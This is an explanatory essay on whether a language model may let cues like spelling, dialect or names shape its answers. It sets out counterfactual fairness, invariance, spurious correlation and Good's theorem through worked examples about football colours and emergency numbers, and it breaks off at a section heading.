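# When a Language Model May Treat a Name, a Dialect or Another Surface Cue as Evidence

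## Cues, the features they indicate, and what a flagged difference shows

The text a user sends to a large language model nearly always contains more than the request. Spelling can indicate a country, a dialect can indicate a region or an ethnic group, and a first name usually indicates a gender. Models often answer differently when only such a detail changes. Sometimes the model has made a reasonable guess about something that matters to the answer, and sometimes it has reacted to a detail that should make no difference. It is hard to tell which has happened, and people who agree on the facts of a case can still disagree about whether the model did anything wrong.

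*Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) uses the term implicit personalisation for the process in which a model infers a user's background from cues in the prompt and tailors its response to it. One of its examples is the question "What color is a football?" An American who asks this probably has a brown ball in mind, while a Briton, who would write "colour", probably means the black and white one. Suppose that a model answers "brown" to the American spelling and "black and white" to the British one. It may have inferred the user's country from the spelling and described the ball that people there call a football. Or "color" may simply have appeared more often near brown footballs in its training text, so that the spelling changes the answer without any estimate of the country. Most users would get the same answer either way. The answers could differ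 for an Englishwoman whose phone changes her spelling to American but who has already mentioned that she lives in Leeds, because a model that estimates her country could take that into account.

In this example the spelling is the *cue*, a surface property of the input that correlates with something about the user or a person the text describes. The user's country is the *target feature*, which the cue may indicate. The *response* is whatever the model returns, such as a sentence, a salary figure or a list of films. A cue that changes the probability of a target feature is an *informative proxy* for it. "I live in Leeds" is not a cue in this sense, because it states the feature outright.

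### What a counterfactual pair measures

To find out whether a cue affects a model's response, researchers build *counterfactual pairs*, two inputs that differ in the cue and are meant to be the same in everything else. They rewrite a question to change the cue, give both versions to the same model and compare the responses. They can subtract one numerical response from the other, but for free text they need a score of how similar the two passages are. A single pair is weak evidence, partly because many chatbots choose their words with some randomness and can answer the same prompt differently. Researchers therefore repeat the comparison over many questions and flag a difference if the average is larger than chance would produce.

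Some cues are easy to insert. For example, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) puts a first name into a line that imitates a chatbot's saved memory of its user. For dialect, however, it uses GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, to rewrite whole prompts from Standard American English into African American Vernacular English.

The weakness of this comparison is its assumption that everything else stays the same. Replacing "color" with "colour" doesn't change what a question means. But in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) ask whether "congress" should become "parliament" when someone converts an American text into a British one. That depends on whether the writer's country shapes what the text is about or only how the writer spells it, and two careful annotators could decide differently.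 Dialect is harder to isolate because a rewrite affects nearly every word. In one of the essay prompts that Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 convert into African-American English, an instruction to support the answer with specific reasons became "Why you say that?" If the converted prompt led to a thinner essay, either the dialect or the vaguer instruction might be responsible.

### How far a cue should move an estimate

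Even a perfectly built pair does not tell anyone how large the difference ought to be. For that one needs to know how much the spelling reveals about the user's country, and here there is a formula. The *odds* of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule, which governs how evidence should change a probability, is simplest when written in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

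The prior odds, which ignore the cue, come from the *base rate*, the share of the relevant population that has the target feature. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the cue is if the feature is present than if it is absent. The posterior odds take the cue into account.

Suppose, using invented figures for the football question, that 60% of a chatbot's users are American, so the prior odds that a user is American are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Suppose also that 95% of the Americans would type "color" and 10% of everyone else would. The likelihood ratio for "color" is then 95 divided by 10, or 9.5, and the posterior odds are 1.5 × 9.5 = 14.25, which is a probability of about 93% that the user is American. For "colour" the ratio is 5 to 90, or 1 to 18, and the probability falls to about 8%. A good reasoner would therefore reach very different conclusions about who wrote each version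 of the question, and could properly answer the two versions differently.

We can ask the same two questions about a homework assistant for British schools, where 2% of the pupils are American. If people's spelling habits are the same there, the likelihood ratio is still 9.5, but "color" raises the probability that a pupil is American only to about 16%. A model that switched to "brown" because of that spelling would describe the wrong ball to most of the pupils who used it. The same cue and the same pair could therefore produce the same flagged difference in both settings, and it would be sensible in one and a mistake in the other.

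Low base rates have the same effect in real data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the example of a randomly chosen American alive on 1 January 2000, whose chance of dying that year was about 0.9%. People who died were ten times as likely to be 75 or older as people who survived. That makes age strong evidence compared with most cues, but learning that the person is 75 or older raises the chance of death to only about 8%. A likelihood ratio of exactly 1 means that the cue carries no information about the feature, so changing the estimate because of it would be an error at any base rate.

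A cue that is informative at first can also stop being so once someone knows the target feature. If the cue then adds no further information about the right answer, the feature *screens off* the cue. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), a forecaster who already knows that the air pressure has dropped learns nothing more about the coming storm from a barometer. Similarly, a user's country ought to screen off the spelling.

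It does so only roughly, though. Somebody who lives in Ohio and writes "colour" may have grown up in Leeds and may still use "football" to mean soccer. Upbringing affects both how people spell and what they call football, so the spelling is still informative even if we know where the user lives now. It would add much less if we knew a more exact target feature, namely which game the user calls football.

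People use the word "spurious" in two senses. In one sense, the link between a falling barometer and a storm is spurious because the barometer does not cause the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* treats this link under the heading of spurious regularities. A falling barometer is still a good reason to take an umbrella. Every cue is spurious in this sense, since nobody's spelling determines the colour of a ball, so calling a cue spurious does not settle whether a model should use it.

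Feder and colleagues mean something narrower, a correlation in the training data that need not hold elsewhere. In their example, a program learns to diagnose patients from several hospitals' medical records. Some hospitals see the disease more often, and each formats its records differently, so the program gives weight to the formatting. Within any one hospital, the formatting doesn't help identify who is ill, and at a new hospital the program's accuracy drops. Similarly, a language model's reliance on a cue is spurious when its response changes with the cue through an association that doesn't depend on any feature that matters to the answer.

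### Two causal diagrams

The chain of cause and effect in the world differs from the one inside the model, and the two are easy to confuse. In the world, the user's country causes the dialect and the spelling (country → spelling), and it also largely determines which ball the user means. Inside the model, the text comes first. It may cause an internal estimate of the user's country, which may then affect the answer (text → estimate → answer). The text also affects the answer through the plain meaning of the question, and possibly through a direct association between "color" and "brown", without any estimate.

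Changing the text tests the second diagram. Deleting the "u" from "colour" does not change the user's nationality, so the experiment would give the same result even if spelling had nothing to do with nationality. Learning whether the cue indicates the feature requires studying how people write.

The pair does give an unusually clear view of the model. In most causal questions, nobody can observe both outcomes for the same case. A patient, for example, either took the drug or did not. But a researcher can give a model both versions of a prompt. Feder and colleagues write that when someone tries to explain a prediction, "the causal system is the predictor itself".

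An experimenter can influence the model's internal estimate of a person's background only indirectly, by changing the text of the prompt. If the experimenter rewrites the text to suggest that the person is British, the model may infer a different background, or none.

### Why the pair cannot decide

The two spellings will produce different answers whether the model infers the user's country from the spelling and answers accordingly or reacts only to the letters. Bayes' rule applies here as it does to the football question. A result that is about equally probable under two hypotheses has a likelihood ratio near 1, so it barely changes the odds between them. A flagged difference does show that the cue has some effect. Its direction can also help a little, since a model that answered "brown" only to the British spelling would hardly be making a sensible inference. But researchers usually find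 a difference in the expected direction, which fits both explanations.

The lack of a difference is ambiguous too, because a model could confidently infer the country and still describe both balls every time as a precaution.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, come about as close as anyone has to settling the matter by looking inside the model. They studied five small open models released in 2024 and 2025. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write 50 pairs of matched dialogues for each of nine groups defined by race, gender or age. In the cued version, each of the user's turns contained a hint, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, teenage slang or a playground game, but never named the group. The neutral version had bland filler in the same places. Every dialogue ended with a request for five films.

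Yan and colleagues then compared the activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer, between the two versions. The more the activations differed, the more the recommended films tended to differ, with a correlation of up to 0.87. Cues associated with Black users and with children shifted the recommendations in all five models, but cues associated with White users did not shift them significantly in any model, and the correlation for those cues was weak.

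Correlation alone would not show that the activations affect the answers, so the researchers also intervened. In three of the models, they suppressed the part of the activations that lies along the average difference for a given kind of cue. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the strongest setting cut the share of films with racial associations by about 13 percentage points in dialogues that mixed cues to race and age. Suppressing a random direction had almost no effect. The intervention was imprecise, since it also made films associated with the user's age group rarer. Still, this is good evidence that cues change the activations and that those changes affect the answers, at least in small models recommending films.

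It is not evidence that the middle link is an estimate of who the user is. If a user mentions Kwanzaa and the model then suggests films connected with the holiday, it may only be continuing the topic, as it would after a mention of skiing. Yan and colleagues say their design cannot separate such continuation from a more abstract representation of the user's group, and they do not claim that the model infers an identity first. So the football question remains ambiguous even when one can see and edit the internal signal. To resolve it, one needs inputs in which the cue and the target feature do not occur together, such as "color" from a user who is plainly British. Such an input is a *held-out variant* if it is new and was not used to flag the difference.

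Even if we knew how a cue leads to an answer, we still wouldn't know whether the model should use the cue that way. Yan and colleagues point out that choosing suitable films for someone who seems to be a child may protect that child, and that suppressing the signal could remove this benefit along with the stereotypes.

There are four main positions on when a model may let a cue affect its response. The first requires *invariance*, meaning that the output must stay the same when the cue changes. The closely related standard of counterfactual fairness requires a decision about a person to be the same as it would have been if their protected attribute, such as race, had been different. The second position treats the cue as evidence like any other, which a rational answerer should weigh exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. The third falls between these two and lets a cue affect the response only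 through a *legitimate feature*, a target feature on which the right answer to this request depends and which the model may properly use. The fourth, held by some philosophers, is that drawing a conclusion about an individual from their group can wrong that individual even when the inference is accurate.

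## The case for ignoring the cue

Researchers developed the case for invariance mostly for classifiers, programs that take in a document or a form and return a label or a score. One worry was that a classifier might treat people worse because of their race or sex, and this led to counterfactual fairness. The other was that it might rely on a pattern in its training data that disappears in other settings, and this led to counterfactual invariance. The mathematics is much the same, and *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows that the standard definitions of the two are equivalent.

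### The same person with a different race

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave counterfactual fairness its formal definition. Write A for the protected attribute, X for everything else that the program knows about the person, and Ŷ(a′) for the prediction it would have made had A been a′. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for every possible prediction y and every value a′,

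P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides describe someone whose actual attribute is a and actual record is x. The definition therefore compares a person with the same person in other circumstances, not with a different person who has a similar record.

Nobody can observe those other circumstances, so Kusner and colleagues calculate them from a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others and on unobserved background factors. They first estimate a person's background factors from what is known about that person (*abduction*). They then change the attribute in the equations (*action*). Finally, they run the equations again with the same background factors to find what the program would have returned (*prediction*).

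The main example is a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and are more likely to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group are also more likely to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than other people and have no more accidents. If the insurer charges more for red cars, members of this group will pay more on average even though they cost the insurer no more than anyone else.

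In an invented example, let A be +1 for members of the group and −1 for everyone else, with equal numbers of each. Let U be a driver's aggressiveness, which has mean 0 and variance 1 and does not depend on race. The driver's liking for red is X = A + U, and the driver costs the insurer Y = 100U pounds more than average. If the insurer knows only X, its best linear prediction of Y is 50X. The coefficient is 50 rather than 100 because half of the variance in X comes from race, which has nothing to do with accidents here.

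Now take a member of the group whose liking for red is 1, so the insurer expects her to cost £50 more than average. In the abduction step, we find U = X − A = 0, so she drives with average aggressiveness. In the action step, we change A to −1. Her liking for red would then have been −1, and the insurer would have expected her to cost £50 less than average. Her race alone makes a difference of £100, so the prediction is unfair to her.

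If the insurer also knows each driver's race, its best prediction becomes 100X − 100A, which equals 100U. It now expects her to cost exactly the average, and it would expect the same if her race were different. This insurer was unfair because it left race off the form, an approach Kusner and colleagues call fairness through unawareness. A developer who deleted every statement of race from users' messages but left their dialect unchanged might have a similar problem.

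The fair insurer still uses the cue, though. If two drivers are of the same race, the one who likes red more pays more, because the difference in their preference comes from aggressiveness. Counterfactual fairness requires only that race make no difference. Requiring that the cue make no difference is stricter, and would stop the insurer from using the colour of the car at all. A test that swaps a name or a dialect in a prompt and counts any change in the response as a failure applies the stricter requirement.

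Counterfactual fairness can reduce accuracy. Kusner and colleagues used a survey of 21,790 American law students to predict first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and entrance-exam scores. The typical error (root-mean-square error) was 0.873 with all of this information and 0.894 without race and sex. Two counterfactually fair predictors had errors of 0.918 and 0.929, 5% to 6% higher than with all the information. But the researchers believe that race and sex bias the first-year grades too. If they are right, the predictor that used all the information was more accurate partly because it predicted the effects of that bias.

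The bigger difficulty is that nobody can fully check the causal model. Kusner and colleagues admit that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, so even experiments on every variable would not generally identify the right one. The meaning of the counterfactual can also be unclear. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, imagine Bob, a Black defendant whom a court assesses using his addresses, jobs and past arrests. If Bob were White, would that mean his parents were White, or his grandparents? Would his White parents have raised him in the same majority-Black neighbourhood? Anthis and Veitch say there is no established answer and do not propose one.

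The same questions arise about someone who writes to a chatbot. If a Black user had grown up White, she might have written in a different dialect, but she might also have written about something else or not written at all. Fawkes and Evans consider models in which every variable takes one of a limited set of values. They show that if every variable depends on the protected attribute, then in almost all such models the only counterfactually fair predictor gives everybody the same answer. Many writers on fairness think that race affects nearly everything about a person's record, so for them the full definition of counterfactual fairness is close to unusable.

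A defender can choose a smaller counterfactual. Kusner and colleagues sketch a version of their definition that objects to only some of the causal routes from the attribute to the decision. They also discuss experiments that randomise the names on job applications, which they interpret as changing one aspect of race, how other people perceive it. I think the same interpretation suits a name swap in a prompt. A researcher can then run the same request under another name and see whether the response changes, without having to work out what the user's life would otherwise have been like.

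### Invariance for text

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, begin with tests of this practical sort. Someone changes "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review and checks whether a program still rates the review as positive. Let Z be the information that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been had Z been z, with all else the same. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

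f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, except perhaps on inputs that have no chance of occurring.

Two chatbot responses can give the same advice in different words, so the equation is too strict for free text. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead require the two prompts to lead to roughly the same range of conclusions, recommendations, assumptions and tone, but allow names, pronouns and phrasing to differ.

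Developers often have no rewritten texts to test with, and may have only a collection of ordinary documents with Z and the label recorded for each. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out what pattern an invariant predictor's outputs must show in such a collection. The pattern depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

When shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it is helpful, the text causes the label. Let Z be how positive the review sounds. Suppose books attract both cheerful reviewers and generous voters, so positive reviews get more helpful votes for a reason unrelated to what they say. An invariant program's predictions must then be independent of Z, which means it predicts "helpful" equally often for positive and negative reviews.

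When a critic settles on a star rating and then writes a film review to explain it, the label causes the text. Let Z be the genre of the film. The predictions must then be independent of genre *among reviews with the same true rating*. The program should do equally well at recognising a five-star comedy and a five-star romance, but it may predict five stars more often for comedies if comedies really do get more of them. (This condition can also apply where the text causes the label, if the link between Z and the label comes from the way someone selected the data.)

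If Z is race or sex, these conditions are two familiar standards of group fairness. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in each group. Equalised odds requires the same rate in each group among people with the same true outcome. The two standards usually conflict, and Veitch and colleagues' result indicates which one follows from counterfactual fairness in a given case.

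Neither condition establishes invariance. Suppose that a lender approves half the applicants in each of two groups, so that approval is independent of group. Fawkes and Evans point out that changing an applicant's group could still change the result for no one or for everyone. It would change everyone's result if half the applicants would be approved only if they belonged to the first group, and the other half only if they belonged to the second. They prove that no set of independence tests limits how many individual results would change. With a language model, researchers can avoid this problem by running both versions of the prompt, as long as the two versions make the same request.

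### When the correlation changes

The best practical argument for invariance is that a correlation learned in one population can fail in another. This happened to the diagnosis program that Feder and colleagues describe. If the program had been invariant to the hospital's writing style, it would have had to rely on the clinical facts, which mean much the same everywhere.

Veitch and colleagues give conditions that guarantee this. Suppose a developer considers only counterfactually invariant predictors and picks the one with the smallest error on the training data. That predictor will also have the smallest error of any invariant predictor in a new population if the causal relationships are the same in both populations, each label is equally common in both, and any other change is limited to the non-causal link between Z and the label.

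The guarantee needs nothing further if the label causes the text. If the text causes the label, the link between Z and the label must also be *purely spurious*, meaning that once we know Z and the part of the text that Z does not affect, the rest of the text gives no more information about the label. The link between enthusiasm and helpfulness might fail this test, since an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review that really is more helpful. If a hidden common cause produces the link, its effect on the label must also simply add to the effect of the text.

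The guarantee compares the predictor only with other invariant predictors. A predictor that uses Z might still do better in the new population, and Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that an invariant predictor can throw away information that would be useful everywhere. They also prove that if the link is purely spurious and more than one label occurs with each value of Z, the invariant predictor has the best worst-case performance of any predictor. This matters to a developer who doesn't know how the link will change.

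They tested the idea on Google's 2018 language model BERT, using Amazon reviews of clothing. They defined "helpful" separately for positive and negative reviews, so that only 30% of the positive reviews in the training data counted as helpful and only 30% of the negative ones as unhelpful. The model could therefore do fairly well by guessing that positive reviews were unhelpful. On test data where both figures were 80%, the ordinary model did worse than chance. Models trained with a penalty for violating the right independence condition did better there, though they were somewhat less accurate on reviews like those in the training data. In a second task, however, where the label caused the text, penalising the wrong kind of dependence made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than using no penalty did.

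This experiment shows that relying on a cue can be disastrous, but not how often that happens, because the researchers created the correlation and then reversed it. Few of the cues in users' messages will reverse so completely. The spelling "colour", for example, will remain more common in British writing than in American writing.

Anthis and Veitch use a similar theorem to answer the objection that fairness reduces accuracy. The objection depends on the training data being representative of the people the predictor will be used on, and often they aren't. For example, a bank may have repayment records only for people who chose to borrow from it, and that choice may depend on both their race and their finances. If the link between race and repayment comes entirely from this selection, the best counterfactually fair predictor on the bank's data is also the most accurate of all predictors for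 the whole population. The theorem also covers some cases in which the outcome itself affects who enters the data, provided the outcome is as common in the data as in the whole population.

But it has no simple counterpart for labels that are wrong, as happens when the police are more likely to record crimes by one group. It also doesn't work for the law-school predictor, because Kusner and colleagues think that race affects the grades as well as who appears in the survey.

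For language models, I think the most awkward condition in Veitch and colleagues' guarantee is that each label's frequency must stay the same. In the football example, with the same invented figures for spelling, suppose that 60% of users are American and, for simplicity, that all of them mean the brown ball and everyone else means the black and white one. A model that follows the spelling is right for 93% of users, while a model that must ignore the spelling and name one ball can be right for at most 60%, by always answering "brown".

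In the British schools, 2% of pupils are American. The model that follows the spelling is right for 90% of pupils there, and the invariant model, which always answers "brown", is right for 2%. The invariant model does much worse than before, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the share of users who want each answer has changed. Such base rates are among the first things to change when a company offers the same chatbot in another country.

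Unlike a classifier, a chatbot can describe both balls. That response is the same whatever the cue, and it is right for everyone, though it takes an extra sentence. It works less well when the user needs a single figure, such as a salary to ask for.

*Against All Likelihood* (2026) suggests another way to use this freedom. It treats the contexts in which people ask a question, such as a persona, a framing or a language, as the populations across which an answer should hold. One could collect a model's answers in several contexts and then ask it what they have in common. This seems sensible when a question has one right answer that some contexts obscure. But in the football example, "brown" and "black and white" have almost nothing in common, and the useful thing to tell the user is why they differ.

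### Deciding what should not matter

This mathematics doesn't determine which cues a model should ignore. Veitch and colleagues informally describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". Their theorems assume the analyst has already chosen Z, just as Kusner and colleagues start with a list of protected attributes that someone else has supplied.

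Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar to show why the data can't supply the list. The grammar produces sentences made up of a food, a linking verb and an adjective, such as "The pizza turned out to be delicious". Each sentence is labeled positive or negative.

A number α, between −1 and 1, controls how closely the food correlates with the sentiment. Positive sentences about pizza and negative sentences about sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4. Negative sentences about pizza and positive sentences about sushi each have probability (1 − α)/4. If α is 0.6, these probabilities are 40% and 10%, so 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive, compared with 20% of those about sushi. Yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the sentiment of a sentence.

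A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose that half of the positive sentences contain "is delicious" and half contain "isn't disappointing", while the negative sentences are split equally between "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious". "Delicious" is equally common in positive and negative sentences, so it has no correlation with the label, but replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the sentiment every time. An analyst who looked only for correlations would miss "delicious" while flagging an irrelevant word like "pizza".

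Eisenstein was responding to Matt Gardner and colleagues, who had argued in 2021 that in a language-understanding task every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. In ordinary text nearly every word correlates with the label to some extent, so under this rule both "delicious" and "pizza" would count as spurious cues. Eisenstein concludes that telling which correlations are dangerous requires knowledge of the subject. His example also supports the practical argument for invariance, because how often people say things varies more between populations than what their words mean. People in another town might prefer sushi to pizza, but they are unlikely to use "delicious" as an insult.

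Even people who know the subject can put the wrong features on the list. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that researchers have used "spurious" for two different kinds of feature. One is like the director's name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", which we can replace without affecting whether the review is positive. The other is like the word "not" in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People who write examples for this task often produce a contradiction by adding a negation, so programs learn to guess "contradiction" whenever they find "not", and researchers therefore counted negation as spurious. But "The differential will not grow" contradicts "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", and deleting "not" removes the contradiction,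 so no one could label this example correctly without knowing whether the word was there.

Joshi and colleagues separate the two using the *probability of necessity*. For a feature of a given example, this is the probability that the correct label would change if the feature were different and the rest of the text stayed the same. One can estimate it by replacing the feature with alternatives that fit the sentence and counting how often the correct label changes, which for Spielberg's name is almost never, so its probability of necessity is about zero.

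Another of their examples concerns word overlap between two sentences, which researchers had also listed as spurious. "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor." It no longer follows if we change "actor" to "teacher", "paid" to "liked" or "doctor" to "guard", but it still does if we change "the actor" to "an actor". Three of the four changes alter the label, so the overlap has a high probability of necessity in this example.

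Joshi and colleagues pair this with the *probability of sufficiency*, the probability that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. "Not" is often necessary for a contradiction but rarely sufficient, since most sentences that contain it contradict nothing. A good program has to use the word together with its context, so making the program invariant to the word would be a mistake.

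The researchers also tested the effect of removing such a feature from a model. When they erased information about overlapping words from the internal representations of RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, its accuracy on the hardest examples fell sharply. Erasing information about a pair of exclamation marks, which they had planted in the data as an irrelevant cue, made little difference.

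Defenders of invariance can reply that they never meant it to cover words like "not". They can restrict the requirement to purely spurious cues, as Veitch and colleagues' strongest guarantee already does. A model would then have to ignore the director's name but could still use negation and overlapping words.

Demir and colleagues apply a restriction of this kind to current language models. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair using a policy they had developed with experts. A pair is "invariant" if both prompts should get the same response, "dependent" if the right response requires the demographic information, and "agnostic" if either treatment is acceptable. They first tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on conversations that never mentioned a person. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to write responses that a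 separate reward model scores highly.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the responses more helpful, but it also widened the differences between groups. Part of the cause was the reward model, which gave the same response a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. Demir and colleagues' most successful remedy takes the responses to both prompts in a pair, swaps the demographic words so that every response refers to the same person, and scores them under one prompt. It then pushes the average scores for the two sets of responses closer together. Like every other remedy they tried, this slowed the growth of the differences but didn't stop it. When they applied the remedies only to the invariant pairs, the responses to the dependent pairs were as good as before. Selective invariance therefore seems feasible, at least for one small model and two attributes.

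It still depends on the labels. Demir and colleagues say their labels express "contestable normative claims", and they are withholding their scoring rubrics to avoid presenting those claims as the truth. I think they are right to be cautious. Someone who thinks a model should adapt its career advice to the user's gender will label a pair differently from someone who thinks it shouldn't, and training data can't settle which of them is right.

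The restriction also doesn't change the result for the football question. An American who types "colour" by mistake still means the brown ball, so the spelling has a probability of necessity of zero. It is also purely spurious in Veitch and colleagues' sense, because the user's country affects both the spelling and the ball they mean, and neither affects the other. By either test, the model should ignore the spelling, as it should the director's name. Yet in the invented example, using the spelling raised the share of users who got the right answer from 60% to 93%. The probability of necessity measures whether changing a cue would change the right answer, and a cue can score zero and still be very good evidence of what that answer is.

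## The case for using the cue as evidence

Supporters of the evidential view, which treats a cue like any other evidence, would use the football question to argue against invariance, because a model that has to ignore the spelling describes the wrong ball more often than necessary.

### Good's theorem

This view rests on the *principle of total evidence*, the principle that a probability estimate should take account of all the relevant evidence one has. Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, asks why anyone should follow it. Some philosophers answer that the laws of probability already require it. They argue that if a forecaster is certain that the barometer has fallen, the probability of rain is the probability of rain given a fall, and sticking to the figure for an ordinary day would be incoherent. Schurz replies that real people make estimates from the few facts they call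 to mind, and that they can persuade themselves to stop believing an unwelcome fact without violating the laws of probability. He asks why they would be worse off for doing so.

A reason to use the cue is that free evidence cannot lower the expected utility of an ideal agent's choice, as the British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. An outcome's *utility* is a number for how good it is, and an act's *expected utility* is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Frank Ramsey had already found much the same result in an unpublished note, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces another early version to a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

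Schurz illustrates the theorem with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella. Taking it gains 3 if it rains and loses 1 if it stays dry, while leaving it at home is worth 0 either way. In a sunny area where the chance of rain is 20%, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so the walker should leave it at home. If the barometer has fallen, the chance of rain is 95% and taking the umbrella is worth 2.8. If it has not fallen, the chance is 15% and taking the umbrella is worth −0.4. The walker should therefore take the umbrella only when the barometer falls. Given these percentages, the barometer must fall on one day in sixteen, so checking it is worth about 0.18 a day on average.

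The general result covers any finite number of acts, facts and cues. Let s be the fact that the agent does not know, such as the user's country, and let u(a, s) be the utility of response a when s is true. An agent that ignores the cue expects

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) u(a, s)

from response a. An agent that has observed cue e uses P(s | e) in place of P(s), and we can write the result as EU(a | e). Good's inequality is then

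Σₑ P(e) maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ EU(a)

The right-hand side is the most an agent can expect if it ignores the cue. The left-hand side is what it can expect, before reading the message, if it plans to look at the cue and choose the best response for what it finds.

To prove this, let a* be the best response for an agent that ignores the cue. The probabilities P(s | e), weighted by how often each cue occurs, average to P(s). An agent that always gives a* therefore does equally well on average whether or not it looks at the cue, so Σₑ P(e) EU(a* | e) = EU(a*), which is the right-hand side. But an agent that has seen the cue can still give a*, so its best response to each cue is at least as good as a*, and the average expected utility of these best responses is at least EU(a*). It is strictly higher if some cue that can occur makes another response better than a*.

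The proof needs several conditions, and Schwarz says in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the conclusion is false without them. Obtaining the evidence must take no time or resources, which is nearly true of a cue already in the user's message. Neither looking at the cue nor choosing a response may affect the unknown fact. For example, the model's answer doesn't change whether a user is in Leeds. The usefulness of a response must depend only on the fact, not on the cue, so the right phone number must be just as useful to someone who used American spelling. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to uncertain evidence, which would include a model's impression that a message is probably in a certain dialect.

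Good's theorem assumes an ideal agent, which is the condition a language model is least likely to meet. The inequality uses the agent's own probabilities, so a model that greatly overestimates the strength of a spelling as evidence can do worse by using it than by ignoring it, even though its probabilities predict a gain. The theorem therefore supports the use of cues by a well-calibrated model, but it doesn't justify trusting whatever use a particular model makes of them.

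### When to answer directly

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "What number do I ring for an ambulance?" The emergency number is 999 in the United Kingdom and 911 in the United States. Suppose also, using invented figures, that 10% of the chatbot's users are in the UK and 90% are in the US, and that British wording, such as "ring" for "call", appears in 60% of messages from the UK and 2% of those from the US.

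The likelihood ratio for British wording is 60 divided by 2, or 30. The prior odds that the user is in the UK are 10 to 90, so the posterior odds are 30 ÷ 9, or about 3.3, which is a probability of 77%. The wording therefore changes the user's more likely nationality from American to British.

The model still should not reply with 999 alone. If a wrong number does 10 units of harm, a 0.23 chance of being wrong gives that reply an expected harm of 0.23 × 10 = 2.3. Giving both numbers is better if it does only 1 unit of harm, because the user has to read a longer answer and pick out the right part.

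The same reasoning gives a general threshold. Let p be the probability that the likeliest answer is right, c the cost of a wrong answer and h the cost of hedging, which here means giving every answer that might be right. Answering directly has an expected cost of (1 − p)c, and hedging costs h for certain. A direct answer is therefore better when (1 − p)c < h, or

p > 1 − h/c

For the emergency number, the threshold is 1 − 1/10, or 90%, and 77% falls short of it. Suppose the model is also 77% sure which ball a user means by "football". A wrong answer there has a loss of only 1, and describing both balls has a loss of 0.3. The threshold is therefore 70%, so the model should describe only the likelier ball. The model could also hedge by asking which country the user is in. That might be only a minor inconvenience in a conversation about sport, but it would delay someone who needs an ambulance.

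The emergency example also shows how much a cue can help. If the model ignored the wording, it could give everyone 911, which would be wrong for 10% of users, or give everyone both numbers. The average loss would be 1 either way. If it uses the wording, it gives both numbers to the 7.8% of users who write in a British way. It gives everyone else 911 alone, because their probability of being in the UK is only about 4%. The average loss falls to 0.48.

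A counterfactual pair would flag this behaviour, because the model gives one number when the message says "call" and two when it says "ring". That difference helps users on average. But 40% of the British users write nothing recognisably British, and all of them get the wrong number. Good's theorem does not guarantee that they benefit, because it concerns the average over everyone who might have sent a message.

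Anyone who finds this unacceptable probably thinks that a wrong emergency number is more than ten times as bad as an unnecessary one. If it is more than about 23 times as bad, the model should, by this calculation, give both numbers to everybody. The wording still moves the estimate from 4% to 77%, but it no longer changes the response. Invariance is then the best policy, even though the model has not had to ignore the wording. A defender of the evidential view can use the same reasoning to explain why it seems right for a chatbot to give everyone the same answer about an overdose but not about a football.

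It also quantifies the drawback of the earlier suggestion that a chatbot could simply describe both balls. In the original football example, a model that follows the spelling and answers directly is wrong for 7% of users, so its average loss is 0.07. Describing both balls to everyone would raise the loss to 0.3. Hedging every such question would add up to a great many unnecessary sentences for people whose meaning was fairly clear.

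In the British schools, where few pupils are American, a model that follows the spelling is right for 90% of pupils. A model that also used the base rate would answer "black and white" whichever spelling it received, and would be right for 98%. To do this, it would need the information that it was working in British schools, which someone would probably have to supply.

### Judging a person by a score and a group

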